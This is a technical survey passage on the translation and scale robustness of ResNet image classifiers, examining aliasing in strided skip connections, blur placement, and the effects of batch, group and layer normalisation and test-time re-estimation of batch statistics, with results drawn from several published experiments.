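A classifier that ignores position also loses information when position is a useful clue, since photographers tend to put the sky at the top and sofas at the bottom. For segmentation of street scenes, Islam and colleagues measured an overlap of 74.0% with zero padding, 73.9% with mirror padding and 69.1% with none. In the outermost 5% of the image, the figures were 72.6%, 71.9% and 63.7%. Removing padding clearly reduces the overlap, but some of the drop may occur because the network no longer has full windows near the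 edge. Comparing zero padding with mirror padding isolates the value of the zeros better, and that difference is only 0.1 points overall. For recognising textures, where position means little, replacing zero padding with mirror padding raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on photographs of ground surfaces from 81.7% to 85.0%.

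## Skip connections

ResNets have skip connections, unlike older networks such as VGG. These connections could affect robustness in three ways: they could break equivariance themselves, pass on faults from other layers, or make the network more robust. Plain skip connections preserve equivariance, but the three strided ones in ResNet-50 break it, and in some experiments aliasing reduced accuracy most at these three. The evidence that skip connections improve robustness is weaker.

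### Why a plain skip connection preserves equivariance

The proof for the ideal network already covers skip connections. A translation only moves values to new positions, so translating a sum gives the same result as translating its parts and then adding them. The residual sum F(x) + x is therefore equivariant whenever F is, and so is a stack of such blocks of any depth.

The experimental results match the algebra. Chaman and Dokmanić reached 100% consistency in ResNets, including one 56 layers deep, without removing the skip connections from any of them.

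The same argument applies to rotation by 90 degrees, which also only moves values, but it does not help there because an ordinary F is not equivariant to rotation.

The proof requires both paths to move by the same distance, which matters for any method that chooses its sampling grid separately for each image. Suppose the main path keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, while the skip connection keeps 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the image moves one place to the right and both grids follow it, the main path's first value moves to position 1, the first place on the odd grid, so it stays first in the output. The skip connection's first value moves to position 2, the second place on the even grid, so it becomes second in the output. The block then adds different pairs of values than before. To avoid this, both paths have to use the same grid.

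### The fault in a strided skip connection

When a block halves the feature map, its skip connection uses a 1 by 1 convolution with a stride of 2. For one channel and one row, this computes

s(i) = w·x(2i).

In two dimensions the filter uses one position in four and ignores the other three. Take a row that alternates between 1 and 0 and wraps around, and let w = 1. For comparison, let the main path contain a three-wide filter that has learned to blur:

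| | Row 1, 0, 1, 0 | Row moved one place: 0, 1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Skip connection, stride 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Main path, (1, 2, 1)/4 with stride 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The main path gives the same output for both rows, but a one-pixel translation cuts the average output of the whole block to a third.

Training cannot fix this by adjusting w. Smoothing combines a value with its neighbours, and a 1 by 1 filter has no weights for the neighbours. It multiplies fine and coarse patterns in the channel by the same w. It can mix channels, so one channel's alternation might happen to cancel another's, but it cannot smooth any single channel.

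The original ResNet-50 has the same flaw in its main path, because the stride is in the first 1 by 1 convolution instead of the 3 by 3 one. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (Tong He and colleagues, 2018) tested a popular variant that moves the stride to the 3 by 3 convolution and leaves the skip connection unchanged. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.21% to 76.66%.

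### How aliasing passes from block to block

A plain skip connection creates no aliasing, but it can preserve aliasing from an earlier layer. If nothing except addition happens between blocks, the input to block L is

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + F(x_(l+1)) + … + F(x_(L−1)),

where l is any earlier block and each F has its own weights. Tan and Gao (2023), in *An Enhanced Low-Resolution Image Recognition Method for Traffic Environments*, derive this sum to explain how ResNets reuse early features. It applies equally to errors. If a strided layer adds a false pattern e to x_l, then e also appears at full strength in x_L, along with whatever the blocks in between make of it. In a network without skip connections, the next convolution could smooth e away. In a ResNet, some F has to produce −e to remove it. ResNet-50 also applies ReLU after each sum, so the formula is exact only where the values stay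 positive.

Skip connections also carry fine detail that is harmless until the next stride. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) point out that this detail bypasses any smoothing the main path has learned. They note that adding the two paths could in theory also cancel fine detail, if both carry the same pattern with opposite signs. They did not measure how much aliasing the plain skip connections pass on, so this part of the case rests on reasoning.

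### The critical-path argument

The same paper uses this reasoning to predict where a ResNet needs a fixed blur:

1. A filter can prevent aliasing only if it acts after the last operation that adds fine detail and before the subsampling.
2. Nonlinear operations such as ReLU create fine detail, and the sum at the end of a skip connection can bring it in from an earlier layer.
3. The "critical path" of a stride is therefore everything between the subsampling and the nearest earlier nonlinearity or skip sum.
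4. If the critical path contains a trainable filter at least two positions wide, the network can learn to smooth there. If it contains only 1 by 1 filters, the network cannot.

Earlier layers might still remove the detail, but the critical path is the last place where the network can remove it. In ResNet-50, the first convolution has 7 by 7 filters, which leave ample room for a learned blur. The strided convolutions in the main path have 3 by 3 filters, which leave some room, and the strided skip connections leave none.

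The argument also concerns where to apply the blur. BlurPool applies it after the ReLU, where the blur removes fine detail that later layers could have used before the next stride. Vasconcelos and colleagues apply it next to the strided convolution and before the ReLU.

### Accuracy by placement of the blur

In *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020), Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues first tested the prediction by adding fixed blurs to one part of ResNet-50 at a time. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, averaged over three training runs, with the blur applied after the convolution or pooling. The unmodified network scored 76.49%.

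| Where the blur was added | Width 3 | Width 5 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided skip connections | 77.15 | 77.12 | 76.83 |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 76.88 | 76.83 | 76.74 |
| Max pooling | 76.56 | 76.43 | 76.35 |
| First convolution | 76.10 | 75.72 | 75.47 |
| Every convolution, strided or not | 73.91 | 70.71 | 68.00 |

The ranking fits the prediction well. Blurring the skip connections helped most, while blurring the first convolution, which could already learn to smooth, lowered accuracy. Combining the first three placements gave 77.47% accuracy, and blurring the skip connections alone gave about two-thirds of that total gain.

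In the 2021 paper, blurring raised accuracy only from 76.40% to 76.65% in EfficientNet-B0, whose subsampling blocks have no skip connection. The missing strided skip connections may not be the only reason for the small gain, because EfficientNet's activation function is also smoother than ReLU and creates less fine detail.

The gain also depends on how the networks are trained. With twice as many passes through the training data and a different code base, the blurred ResNet-50 scored only 0.4 points higher than the unmodified one (77.76% versus 77.36%). When both networks were trained on randomly altered images, it scored 1.1 points higher.

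A blur before or after the 1 by 1 convolution reduces aliasing, but it also brings in the three positions out of four that the skip connection used to ignore, so either effect could explain the better accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the second explanation on other layers by putting the blur and the subsampling before the trainable filter, so that the filter covers a wider area. That version scored lower than the ordinary blur, which suggests that the wider area does not explain the gain. The test works only for filters wider than one position, so they could not apply it to the skip connections, where the gain was largest.

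### Results on shifted test sets

None of the shifted test sets for which the two papers give results isolates a geometric change. The main one is ImageNet-C, which damages photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. Its score divides a network's error by that of AlexNet and averages over the 15 types, so lower is better. The 2020 paper gives these results for ResNet-50:

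| Where the blur was added | Error on ordinary images (%) | ImageNet-C score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 23.5 | 71.4 |
| Strided skip connections | 22.9 | 70.9 |
| Max pooling | 23.4 | 72.0 |
| Strided convolutions in the main path | 23.2 | 71.6 |
| Skip connections and strided convolutions | 22.5 | 70.9 |
| All three | 22.5 | 70.0 |

The skip connections were the only single place where adding blur improved the score. The improvement was small, but the relative error on pixelated images rose from 80% to 84%. Elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image, is the only geometric corruption among the 15. Its relative error fell from 82% to 81%, whether the blur was in the skip connections alone or in all three places.

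Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that their network beats BlurPool on ImageNet-C (70.0% against 73.4%, where lower is better). But their unmodified ResNet-50 scored 71.4%, so much of the lead comes from how they trained the network rather than where they placed the filters.

The other test sets with reported results are less directly related to geometric shift. On ImageNet-V2, which contains newly collected photographs similar to the originals, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 65.2% with all three blurs. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, it rose from 24.4% to 25.2%. On Meta-Dataset, which tests how well a network learns new classes from a few examples, blurring only the skip connections of several ResNet-18s gave an average accuracy of 74.80%, compared with 74.82% for blurring every strided layer. The 2021 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues also mentions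 ObjectNet, whose photographs vary in rotation and viewpoint, but gives no accuracy for it.

The finding that aliasing is most harmful in the strided skip connections is therefore about accuracy on ordinary and corrupted images. It gives good reason to suspect that those connections also cause failures under translation, but neither paper measures how often the predicted label changes when the image moves. Zhang did measure this for BlurPool, but BlurPool blurs the max pooling and strided convolutions as well as the strided skip connections, so his results don't isolate the effect of the skip connections.

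### Averaging before the 1 by 1 convolution

Two years before these experiments, He et al. introduced a simpler repair in a network they called ResNet-D. They put 2 by 2 average pooling with a stride of 2 before the skip connection's 1 by 1 convolution and reduced the convolution's stride to 1. They wanted to use the three-quarters of the feature map that the skip connection had ignored, and they did not mention aliasing. The change raised accuracy from 76.87% to 77.16%. Together with two other changes to the network, it slowed training by only about 3%.

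The average also acts as a short blur. It turns both 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 into 0.5, 0.5, so shifting the alternating pattern by one place no longer changes the output. As with BlurPool, the mean of the output stays the same under a wrap-around translation, but the individual outputs can change. For example, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0.5, 0.5, but shifting it one place gives 0, 0, 1, 1, which becomes 0, 1. A later ReLU can therefore still make the mean depend on the translation.

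*Improved Residual Networks for Image and Video Recognition* (2020) uses 3 by 3 max pooling in the skip connection instead, on the grounds that it improves translation invariance. The sampling argument gives little support for that choice. With a window of 3 and a stride of 2, a single 1 in a row of zeros produces one 1 in the output if it falls at the centre of a window and two if it falls between two centres, so shifting the input by one pixel can double the average of the output.

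Other evidence suggests that the skip connection matters less than Vasconcelos and colleagues found. *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2020) added Zhang's blurs to a ResNet-50 and then removed them from one part at a time.

| Places with a blur of width 3 | Accuracy (%) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
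| None | 76.30 | 536 |
| Max pooling, skip connections, strided convolutions | 76.83 | 456 |
| Max pooling, strided convolutions | 76.84 | 483 |
| Strided convolutions | 76.67 | 519 |

Lee and colleagues found that removing the blur from the skip connections made no difference to accuracy, and left it out of their final network. But in 2020 experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, adding this blur to a network that already had blurred strided convolutions lowered the error from 23.2% to 22.5%. The two groups placed their filters differently relative to the ReLU and used different training settings, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both groups measured accuracy rather than consistency, so their results don't establish how much a blurred skip connection helps under translation.

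### Small and large versions of one feature

Skip connections may help a network recognise objects at different sizes. Within a block, F(x) has passed through more convolutions than x, so each of its values depends on a larger area of the image. If a channel of x responds to a small spotted texture and the same channel of F(x) responds to a larger version of it, their sum responds to both.

Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for such channels in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. For each channel, a program generated one image that excited it as strongly as possible in x and another that did so in F(x). A channel counted as scale-invariant if it passed two tests:

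- Doubling the size of the first image's content increased the channel's response in F(x).
- After the sum, the responses to the two images differed by a factor of less than 1.5.

Of the 77 channels that passed, 46 were in the second block of stage 3 and 23 in the second block of stage 2, about 18% of each block's channels. Only two were in a block with a strided skip connection. A plain skip connection adds each channel to its counterpart unchanged, while the 1 by 1 convolution in a strided one mixes the channels first, which may make such pairings less likely.

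Longon then tested whether these channels affect the predicted labels. In the two blocks with the most of them, he replaced the output of each scale-invariant channel with its average value, which removes information about the particular image. He did the same to equal numbers of other channels, chosen at random in ten separate draws. He tested on ImageNet photographs enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height. To make the comparison fair, he used only random sets whose replacement did about as much damage as replacing the scale-invariant channels, or more, on unenlarged images.

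Removing the scale-invariant channels did relatively more harm on enlarged images. The effect appeared at every level of enlargement but was small, and Longon calls the findings tentative. The experiment removed whole channels after the sum, so it shows that these channels matter for enlarged images but not that the skip connection makes them useful. Longon did not test reduced images, on which ResNets lose far more accuracy.

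### Networks with and without skip connections

The most direct test would be to train two networks that differ only in their skip connections and compare them on moved, rotated and resized images. Longon proposes this test for changes of scale as future work. No such published experiment has been found for any geometric shift, although several are similar.

Tan and Gao compared 20-layer networks with and without skip connections on CIFAR-10 images at three resolutions. The network with skip connections was ahead by 1.2 points at 32 pixels, 1.2 at 16 and 1.0 at 8, so its advantage did not grow as the images lost detail. But they apparently trained new networks at each resolution. If so, the test images were no smaller than the training images, and there was no geometric shift.

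In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks from random weights on small pictures at the left edge of a black canvas, then tested them on the same pictures all over the canvas. ResNet-50 did poorly at new positions despite its global average pooling. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, did well on most of the five datasets. VGG16 has no skip connections, but it reached about 98% with global average pooling added. Skip connections are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of invariance. It is unclear whether they help or harm it, because the three networks differ in many other ways. ResNet-50's accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which Biscione and Bowers link to strides. The strided skip connections could contribute to this pattern, but the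 experiment did not separate their effect from that of the other strided layers.

Comparisons of ResNets with VGGs, such as the one that used the ManiFool search for harmful transformations, have the same weakness.

Even a well-matched pair can mislead if one network is simply less accurate. He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks with the same depth, width and number of parameters when they introduced the ResNet in 2015:

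| ImageNet error (%) | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

If both 34-layer networks were tested on shrunken images, the plain one would probably fail sooner, because tolerance of small images rises with general accuracy. At these accuracies, Kirupakaran's fitted line predicts a characteristic scale of roughly 0.72 for the plain network and 0.68 for the residual one. A gap of that size would therefore not be evidence that skip connections help with scale in particular. Less accurate networks may also have more near-ties between classes, which would make them less consistent under translation.

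The 18-layer pair largely avoids this problem, because the errors differ by only 0.06 points. Comparing the two networks would still mix any benefits of skip connections with the effects of aliasing in the strided ones, since these residual networks also use a stride of 2 wherever a skip connection joins feature maps of different sizes. A third 18-layer network that averages before subsampling in each strided skip connection would help separate the two effects.

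## Normalisation layers

ResNet-50 has 53 batch normalisation layers, one after each convolution. They preserve translation equivariance exactly, so they cannot cause failures in the way that strides and zero padding do. But Gunasekar's ResNet-18 lost less than half as much accuracy at unfamiliar positions after two changes, one of which was replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation. The usual explanation, that the averages stored during training no longer fit the test images, works better for changes of size than for translation.

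### Formulas for four normalisation layers

Normalisation keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, which makes deep networks easier to train. A normalisation layer replaces a value x in channel c with

y = γ(c)·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β(c),

where γ(c) and β(c) are learned numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean μ and the variance σ² come from a set S of values that includes x:

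μ = (1/|S|)·Σ x and σ² = (1/|S|)·Σ (x − μ)².

The four common layers differ only in the choice of S. The last column of the table gives the size of S for a batch of 32 images in stage 1 of ResNet-50, where the feature map has 56 by 56 positions and 256 channels.

| Layer | Values in S | Size of S |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | One channel, all positions, all images in the batch | 100,352 |
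| Instance normalisation | One channel, all positions, one image | 3,136 |
| Group normalisation, 32 groups | Eight channels, all positions, one image | 25,088 |
| Layer normalisation | All channels, all positions, one image | 802,816 |

Group normalisation with a single group is the same as layer normalisation, and with one group per channel it is the same as instance normalisation.

During training, batch normalisation computes μ and σ² from the current batch and keeps a running average of each. At test time it uses the stored averages m(c) and v(c), so the layer reduces to

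y = A(c)·x + B(c),

with the constants A(c) = γ(c)/√(v(c) + ε) and B(c) = β(c) − A(c)·m(c). The other three layers compute their statistics from the test image itself, so each output value depends on the whole image.

### Two theorems on translation

Scanvic and colleagues proved in 2025 exactly which normalisation layers are equivariant to wrap-around translation for every image and every setting of the learned parameters:

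- **Whole-pixel translation.** A layer is equivariant if and only if γ and β are the same at every position, or the layer has no γ and β.
- **Continuous translation, including fractions of a pixel.** A layer is equivariant if and only if it meets the condition above and computes its standard deviation over at least all positions of the feature map.

Subtracting the mean never breaks equivariance, because the mean either moves with the image or is the same everywhere. Learned parameters that vary with position break it, because they stay in place while the image moves. For example, if the learned scale γ is 1 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere, a feature in that corner is kept, but it is multiplied by 0 if the image shifts and moves it out of the corner.

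The condition on the standard deviation comes from aliasing. ConvNeXt uses a variant of layer normalisation that computes σ separately at each position, across the channels only. If a feature map is zero except at one point, a half-pixel translation spreads that point into ripples that fade with distance. Normalising each position separately after the translation makes the faint ripples as strong as the peak, whereas normalising before it leaves them faint. If σ is computed over all positions, the layer divides the whole map by one number, which creates no new detail. An ideal fractional translation does not change that number, because it preserves the mean and the sum of squares.

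Scanvic and colleagues checked the theorems on the feature maps that enter the 20 batch normalisation layers of a trained ResNet-18 when it processes ImageNet validation images. They translated each map before normalising it and, separately, after normalising it, then measured the cosine distance between the two results, which is 0 if they match.

| Layer | Error, whole-pixel | Error, continuous |
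|---|---|---|
| Batch, stored averages | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Batch, statistics of the current batch | 9.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instance | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Layer, with separate γ and β at each position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layer, across channels only (ConvNeXt) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Alias-free layer (AFC) | 9.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The errors match the theorems. The layer normalisation that failed both tests differs from the formula above, which has one γ and one β per channel and meets both conditions. Group normalisation also meets them, although Scanvic and colleagues did not measure it. The results also support the change Michaeli and colleagues made in AFC, where σ is computed over channels and positions together.

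Batch normalisation passes both tests. If it harms robustness, it must do so in another way, for example by changing what the filters learn or by applying stored averages that do not suit the test images.

### Batch and group normalisation at new positions

Gunasekar compared two versions of ResNet-18, one with batch normalisation and one with group normalisation and weight standardisation, on CIFAR-10 images moved around a plain canvas. Weight standardisation gives the weights of each filter a mean of zero and a fixed variance.

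| ResNet-18 | Accuracy at the centre (%) | Accuracy at the worst position (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, no augmentation | 90.85 | 81.82 | 9.0 |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation, no augmentation | 91.48 | 87.97 | 3.5 |
| Group normalisation and weight standardisation, random flips and crops of up to 4 pixels | 95.96 | 95.63 | 0.3 |

The two versions are almost equally accurate at the centre, so the smaller loss is not just a result of higher accuracy. But the experiment introduced group normalisation and weight standardisation together, so it cannot show whether one of them or the combination helped. Training two more networks, each with only one of the changes, would separate their effects. The difference also matters less in ordinary practice, because mild cropping in training makes both kinds of ResNet nearly insensitive to these translations.

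Gunasekar's explanation is that the stored averages come from the training images and become inaccurate when the test distribution shifts. Group normalisation stores no averages, so it would avoid the problem.

### Stored averages under translation and shrinking

A simple channel shows when stored averages go stale. Suppose that the channel equals a wherever an object is and 0 elsewhere, and that the object covers a fraction p of the positions. Then

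mean = p·a
standard deviation = a·√(p(1 − p)).

Moving the object leaves p unchanged, so both statistics stay the same and the stored averages remain correct. In a real network, translation can still change the statistics slightly, because the object may meet the zero padding at the border or fall differently on the grid of a strided layer. In Gunasekar's test the whole picture stays on the canvas, so any mismatch between the stored averages and the actual statistics must come from such effects. Re-estimating the averages at each of the 289 positions would show how large these effects are, but Gunasekar's study does not include that test.

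By contrast, halving the object's width and height reduces p to a quarter of its old value. The table follows a channel with p = 0.25 through normalisation (γ = 1, β = 0, ε = 0), ReLU and global average pooling.

| Test image | p | Normalised value on the object | Average after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.433 |
| Object moved | 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.433 |
| Object half as wide and high, stored statistics | 0.0625 | 1.73 | 0.108 |
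| Object half as wide and high, per-image statistics | 0.0625 | 3.87 | 0.242 |

With stored statistics, the average falls in proportion to the object's area, to a quarter of its old value, whereas with per-image statistics it falls only to 56%. However, per-image statistics also more than double the value on the object itself, and later layers may never have received values that high in training. The example therefore gives a reason why normalisation could matter for shrunken images, but it does not establish which statistics give better accuracy. It also does not account for filters responding differently to a smaller version of the same object.

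Stored averages can also be inaccurate without reducing accuracy, so a mismatch in the statistics alone does not show that normalisation caused an error. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with random crops that left strips of zeros along some edges. The test images had no strips, so the stored averages did not match them, yet accuracy was 94.8%. Accuracy fell to 92.8% when they replaced the stored averages with averages over the test images, and returned to 94.8% when they computed the new averages from randomly cropped copies of the test images.

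### Position information in per-image statistics

When a normalisation layer computes μ and σ over all positions in the test image, a change anywhere in the image alters the output everywhere. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues, 2025) showed that a network can learn to use this to pass information about position across an image.

In one experiment, a one-dimensional convolutional network was trained to output the position of each number in a row of 600 random numbers. The network had 32 layers, zero padding and a stride of 1, and each output depended on inputs up to 64 places away. Without normalisation, it could locate only the numbers within 64 places of an end, where it could detect the padding, and its average output was the same for every place in the middle. With instance normalisation, it learned to locate all 600 numbers.

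Pfrommer and colleagues propose that the border signal passes between neighbouring positions. Two nearby positions receive partly the same input, so one can alter the shared mean and variance in a pattern that can be detected at the other. To test this, they fed two separate rows of 129 numbers through the same filters, with normalisation as the only link between them, and trained the network to tell the rows apart. It succeeded only when the two rows had about half of their numbers in common. A single exchange could carry the border signal at most about 192 positions, and the middle of the 600-position row is 300 positions from either end, so the signal must have travelled in several steps.

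This does not conflict with the theorems, because the position information still comes from the zero padding and normalisation only spreads it further. A network with wrap-around padding and no strides would have no position information for normalisation to spread.

Group normalisation also carried position information, and carried it further when the network had more groups. Batch normalisation did so with batches of four rows, but only when it used the current batch's statistics rather than stored averages. An ordinary ResNet-50 uses stored averages at test time, so it cannot pass on position information in this way. Gunasekar's network with group normalisation could, but it was nevertheless more robust than the ResNet-50. Pfrommer and colleagues trained their network to find positions in random noise, so their result shows that normalisation can carry position information, but not that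 it does so in image classifiers.

### Batch normalisation and structured noise

Another possibility is that batch normalisation magnifies small differences between inputs. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that it can do this to an extreme degree. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For every depth m, they proved that some network with batch normalisation has a Lipschitz constant of at least

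C·e^(g·m),

where C and g are positive constants. The network needs no ReLU, and its weight matrices preserve all distances, so the growth comes from normalisation alone.

The proof treats a batch as a matrix with one row per example. In one batch, some columns are linear combinations of others, so the matrix has less than full rank, and no later layer can raise the rank. A second batch differs only slightly from the first but has full rank. With suitable weights, normalisation enlarges this difference layer by layer until the two outputs are a fixed distance apart, however small the original difference was.

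This is a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues tried random pairs of nearby inputs, even the 95th percentile of the ratio hardly grew with depth. The theorem also assumes that each layer uses the statistics of the current batch. A trained ResNet normally uses stored averages, which turn the layer into a fixed linear operation, so the proof does not apply to it directly.

Soleymani and colleagues then tested noise on single images, treating each image as a matrix of pixels. Their networks were a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two datasets of handwritten digits and clothing. They compared four kinds of noise with equal energy:

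- independent noise in every pixel
- one random offset for each column
- one random offset for each row
- noise that only strengthens or weakens patterns already present in the image's rows and columns

The noise confined to existing patterns reduced ResNet-56's accuracy much less than the other kinds did, as the theory predicts. However, row and column offsets were also harmful, although they often left the image's measured rank unchanged or lowered it, so rank alone cannot explain their effect.

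On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Soleymani and colleagues also trained matching networks without batch normalisation. The networks with batch normalisation often stayed accurate under weak noise and then failed abruptly as it grew stronger, while those without it lost accuracy more gradually. This is direct evidence that batch normalisation affects robustness to noise, at least in small networks.

This is weak evidence about geometric shift, because none of the four kinds of noise moves, rotates or resizes anything. A whole-pixel wrap-around translation only reorders the rows and columns of an image, which leaves its rank unchanged, so the proposed mechanism gives no reason to expect a failure.

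### Re-estimating the statistics on test images

If stored averages do not suit the test images, the simplest remedy is to compute new ones. The method needs no labels and leaves every weight as it is. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, use this procedure:

1. Collect n test images that share the same kind of shift.
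2. Run them through the network and compute each channel's mean μₜ and variance σₜ² at every batch normalisation layer.
3. Blend these with the stored mean μₛ and variance σₛ²:

 μ = (N·μₛ + n·μₜ)/(N + n)
 σ² = (N·σₛ² + n·σₜ²)/(N + n)

4. Normalise with the blended values and read off the labels.

The network weights the stored statistics as if they came from N images. With N = 0 it uses only the test statistics, and a very large N gives ordinary batch normalisation. A moderate N helps when there are few test images, because their statistics are unreliable.

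On the damaged photographs of ImageNet-C, the method raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7% and lowered its relative error score from 76.7% to 62.2%. With N = 16, a single test image lowered the score to 71.4%. With N = 0, the method needed about eight images to do better than the unmodified network, and 32 gave most of the gain. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar rise in accuracy, from 39.2% to 48.7%, and also recommends samples of about 32 images.

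In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) reached a score of 60.28% by normalising with the statistics of each test batch. An image's predicted label can then depend on the other images in its batch. They largely avoided this problem by computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reusing them for the rest, which reduced performance only slightly.

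Re-estimation does not help some networks pretrained on very large datasets. Schneider and colleagues found no improvement in a network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and Nado and colleagues found that re-estimation worsened the performance of a network pretrained on 300 million images.

### Little evidence of a gain under geometric shift

The ImageNet-C averages barely measure robustness to geometric shift, because only one of the 15 corruptions is geometric. ObjectNet is a closer test because it shows objects at unusual rotations and from unusual viewpoints. Schneider and colleagues compared four versions of ResNet-50 on it, including one that used Fixup, a way of choosing the starting weights that lets a ResNet train without normalisation layers. The table also gives results for ImageNet-C with one corruption at a time and with all corruptions shuffled together. Lower numbers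 are better throughout.

| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet, error (%) | ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time, score (%) | ImageNet-C, shuffled, error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, stored | 78.2 | 76.7 | 61.1 |
| Batch normalisation, re-estimated | 76.0 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Group normalisation | 70.8 | 72.4 | 57.3 |
| Fixup, no normalisation | 71.5 | 72.0 | 56.8 |

Re-estimation lowered the ObjectNet error by only 2.2 points. Even that gain may not come from correcting geometric shift, because ObjectNet also has different backgrounds and objects. Schneider and colleagues attribute the weak result to the variety of the photographs. One mean and one variance can correct a change that all images share, but not a different change in each image. Re-estimation also barely helped on the shuffled corruptions, which supports this explanation.

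The networks without batch normalisation did about seven points better on ObjectNet than the one with stored averages. This agrees with Gunasekar's comparison and extends it to ImageNet-sized networks. Higher general accuracy does not explain the difference, because the Fixup network's error on ordinary ImageNet images was 24.2%, close to the batch normalisation network's 23.9%. Per-image statistics cannot be the whole explanation either, because the Fixup network computes none. Differences in training may account for part of it, since Schneider and colleagues trained the Fixup and group normalisation networks themselves but used a ready-made network with batch normalisation.

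Burns and Steinhardt describe the ideal case for re-estimation, in which a shift turns every value x of a channel into a·x + b, with the same a and b for all images and positions. Re-estimating the mean and variance then reverses the change exactly. A uniform loss of contrast comes close to this case. Translation and rotation mainly rearrange content, so the method has little to correct.

Re-estimation can reduce accuracy when only some positions change. Burns and Steinhardt covered the outer three quarters of each image's area with a black border. Re-estimation lowered accuracy on these images from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The border changes the channel statistics, so re-estimation shifts and rescales the visible part even though that part had not changed.

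Shrinking an image onto a black background also leaves most of the frame empty. The border experiment is therefore a reason for caution in interpreting the half-sized object example, where recomputing the statistics restored part of the lost average.

### Failure when class frequencies change

Different shifts can change a channel's statistics in the same way. In the example, p falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 if every object shrinks to a quarter of its area. Over a whole batch, it falls by the same amount if the objects keep their size but only a quarter of the images contain one. In the second case the stored averages are still suitable, and re-estimating them changes the network's response to an unchanged object.

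Burns and Steinhardt give an example with two classes and one feature. The feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both classes and a mean of −2 in class A and 2 in class B. A classifier that goes by the sign of the feature is wrong 2.3% of the time. Now suppose that seven-eighths of the test images belong to class A. The overall mean becomes

(7/8)·(−2) + (1/8)·2 = −1.5.

Re-estimation moves this mean back to 0 by adding 1.5 to every value, so class A is centred on −0.5 and the classifier mislabels about 31% of class A images. Rescaling by the new standard deviation does not help, because it does not change the sign of any value. Without re-estimation, the error would have stayed at 2.3%.

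Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, found a similar problem in practice. Paul trained networks on one of three collections of leaf photographs and tested them on another, giving six pairs. The score was macro-F1, an average over classes that balances missed cases against false alarms and runs from 0 to 1. Re-estimation lowered ResNet-50's score in all six pairs, by 0.119 on average. Across three architectures, the harm tended to be greater where class frequencies differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.621. This correlation is less certain than one from 18 independent results, because its 18 results come from the same six pairs. The collections differ more in lighting and background than in geometry.

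The later layers appear to be most sensitive to class frequencies. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes, re-estimation raised the accuracy of Burns and Steinhardt's network from 72.3% to 83.6%. When the test images came from a single class, accuracy with re-estimation fell below 50%. Keeping the stored averages in the last 16 of the 37 batch normalisation layers prevented most of this drop, while keeping them in the first 16 did not. Early layers respond mainly to edges and colours, which occur in every class, whereas later layers respond to features of particular classes.

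## Finding which component is at fault

Strides, zero padding, strided skip connections and normalisation can all affect a ResNet's robustness, and a fall in accuracy looks much the same whichever one is responsible. Researchers can measure how the outputs or internal features change when the image moves, or they can replace one component, retrain the network and compare. Measurement takes less compute and narrows down the possible causes, but only replacement tests whether a component causes the failure.

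### Translation-sensitivity maps

A translation-sensitivity map shows how much a network's output changes for every direction and distance of movement. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, made such maps for MNIST digits centred in a black frame of 40 by 40 pixels:

1. Run the centred digit through the network and store the ten class scores.
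2. Move the digit by up to 10 pixels horizontally and vertically, which gives 21 by 21 positions, and record the scores at each one.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance between each set of scores and the stored set.
4. Divide by the median distance between the scores of different classes.
5. Average over many digits of the same class and draw the result as a heat map.

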